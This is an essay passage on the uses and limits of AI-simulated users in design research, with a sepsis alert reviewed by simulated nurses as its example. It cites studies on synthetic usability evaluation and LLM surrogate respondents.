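Simulated users are attractive because real ones are hard to get. In *Examining Challenges to Co-Design Digital Health Interventions With End Users*, a systematic review, 112 of 171 studies reported difficulties with the number or variety of users. A simulated nurse can review 40 drafts at any hour, and no colleague has to cover patients in the meantime.

AI models can also find real faults. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025), a model inspected two apps and found 73% of the usability problems in one and 77% in the other, while five human experts together found 57% and 63%. The model was standing in for usability specialists rather than users, which is probably an easier role, since a specialist can recognize a confusing screen without being confused by it.

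*UnexpectedParrots* uses simulated people to improve a study before real people take part. A model generates 50 people with different backgrounds, and researchers read the reasoning behind their answers to see whether they interpreted a question as intended. A design team could check an alert the same way. If one simulated nurse reads "RR" as respiratory rate and another reads it as relative risk, the designer can see that the label is ambiguous without knowing how many real nurses would misread it. But if most simulated nurses prefer bars to a ranked list, the designer can only find out whether real nurses agree by asking them.

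Researchers who use these methods often recommend them for preparing a study. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which is about surveys of security professionals, suggests that simulated answers could help pilot a questionnaire, but warns that they may understate disagreement among respondents. Notini, Kochoska and Perkel (2026), in *Encounters between Artificial and Human Intelligences in Early-Stage Innovation Work*, recommend using AI-generated users to sharpen hypotheses and research questions before fieldwork. They argue that a team that skips the fieldwork will miss what people do in context and won't develop a shared understanding of the problem.

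For the sepsis alert, a team could show its drafts to simulated nurses and correct ambiguous labels and missing units before asking real nurses to leave the ward. It should be slower to discard a whole design on the simulated nurses' advice, because real nurses would then never see it. If the ward can spare its nurses for only an hour, they can use it to discuss whether 20% is the right threshold and who should be paged.
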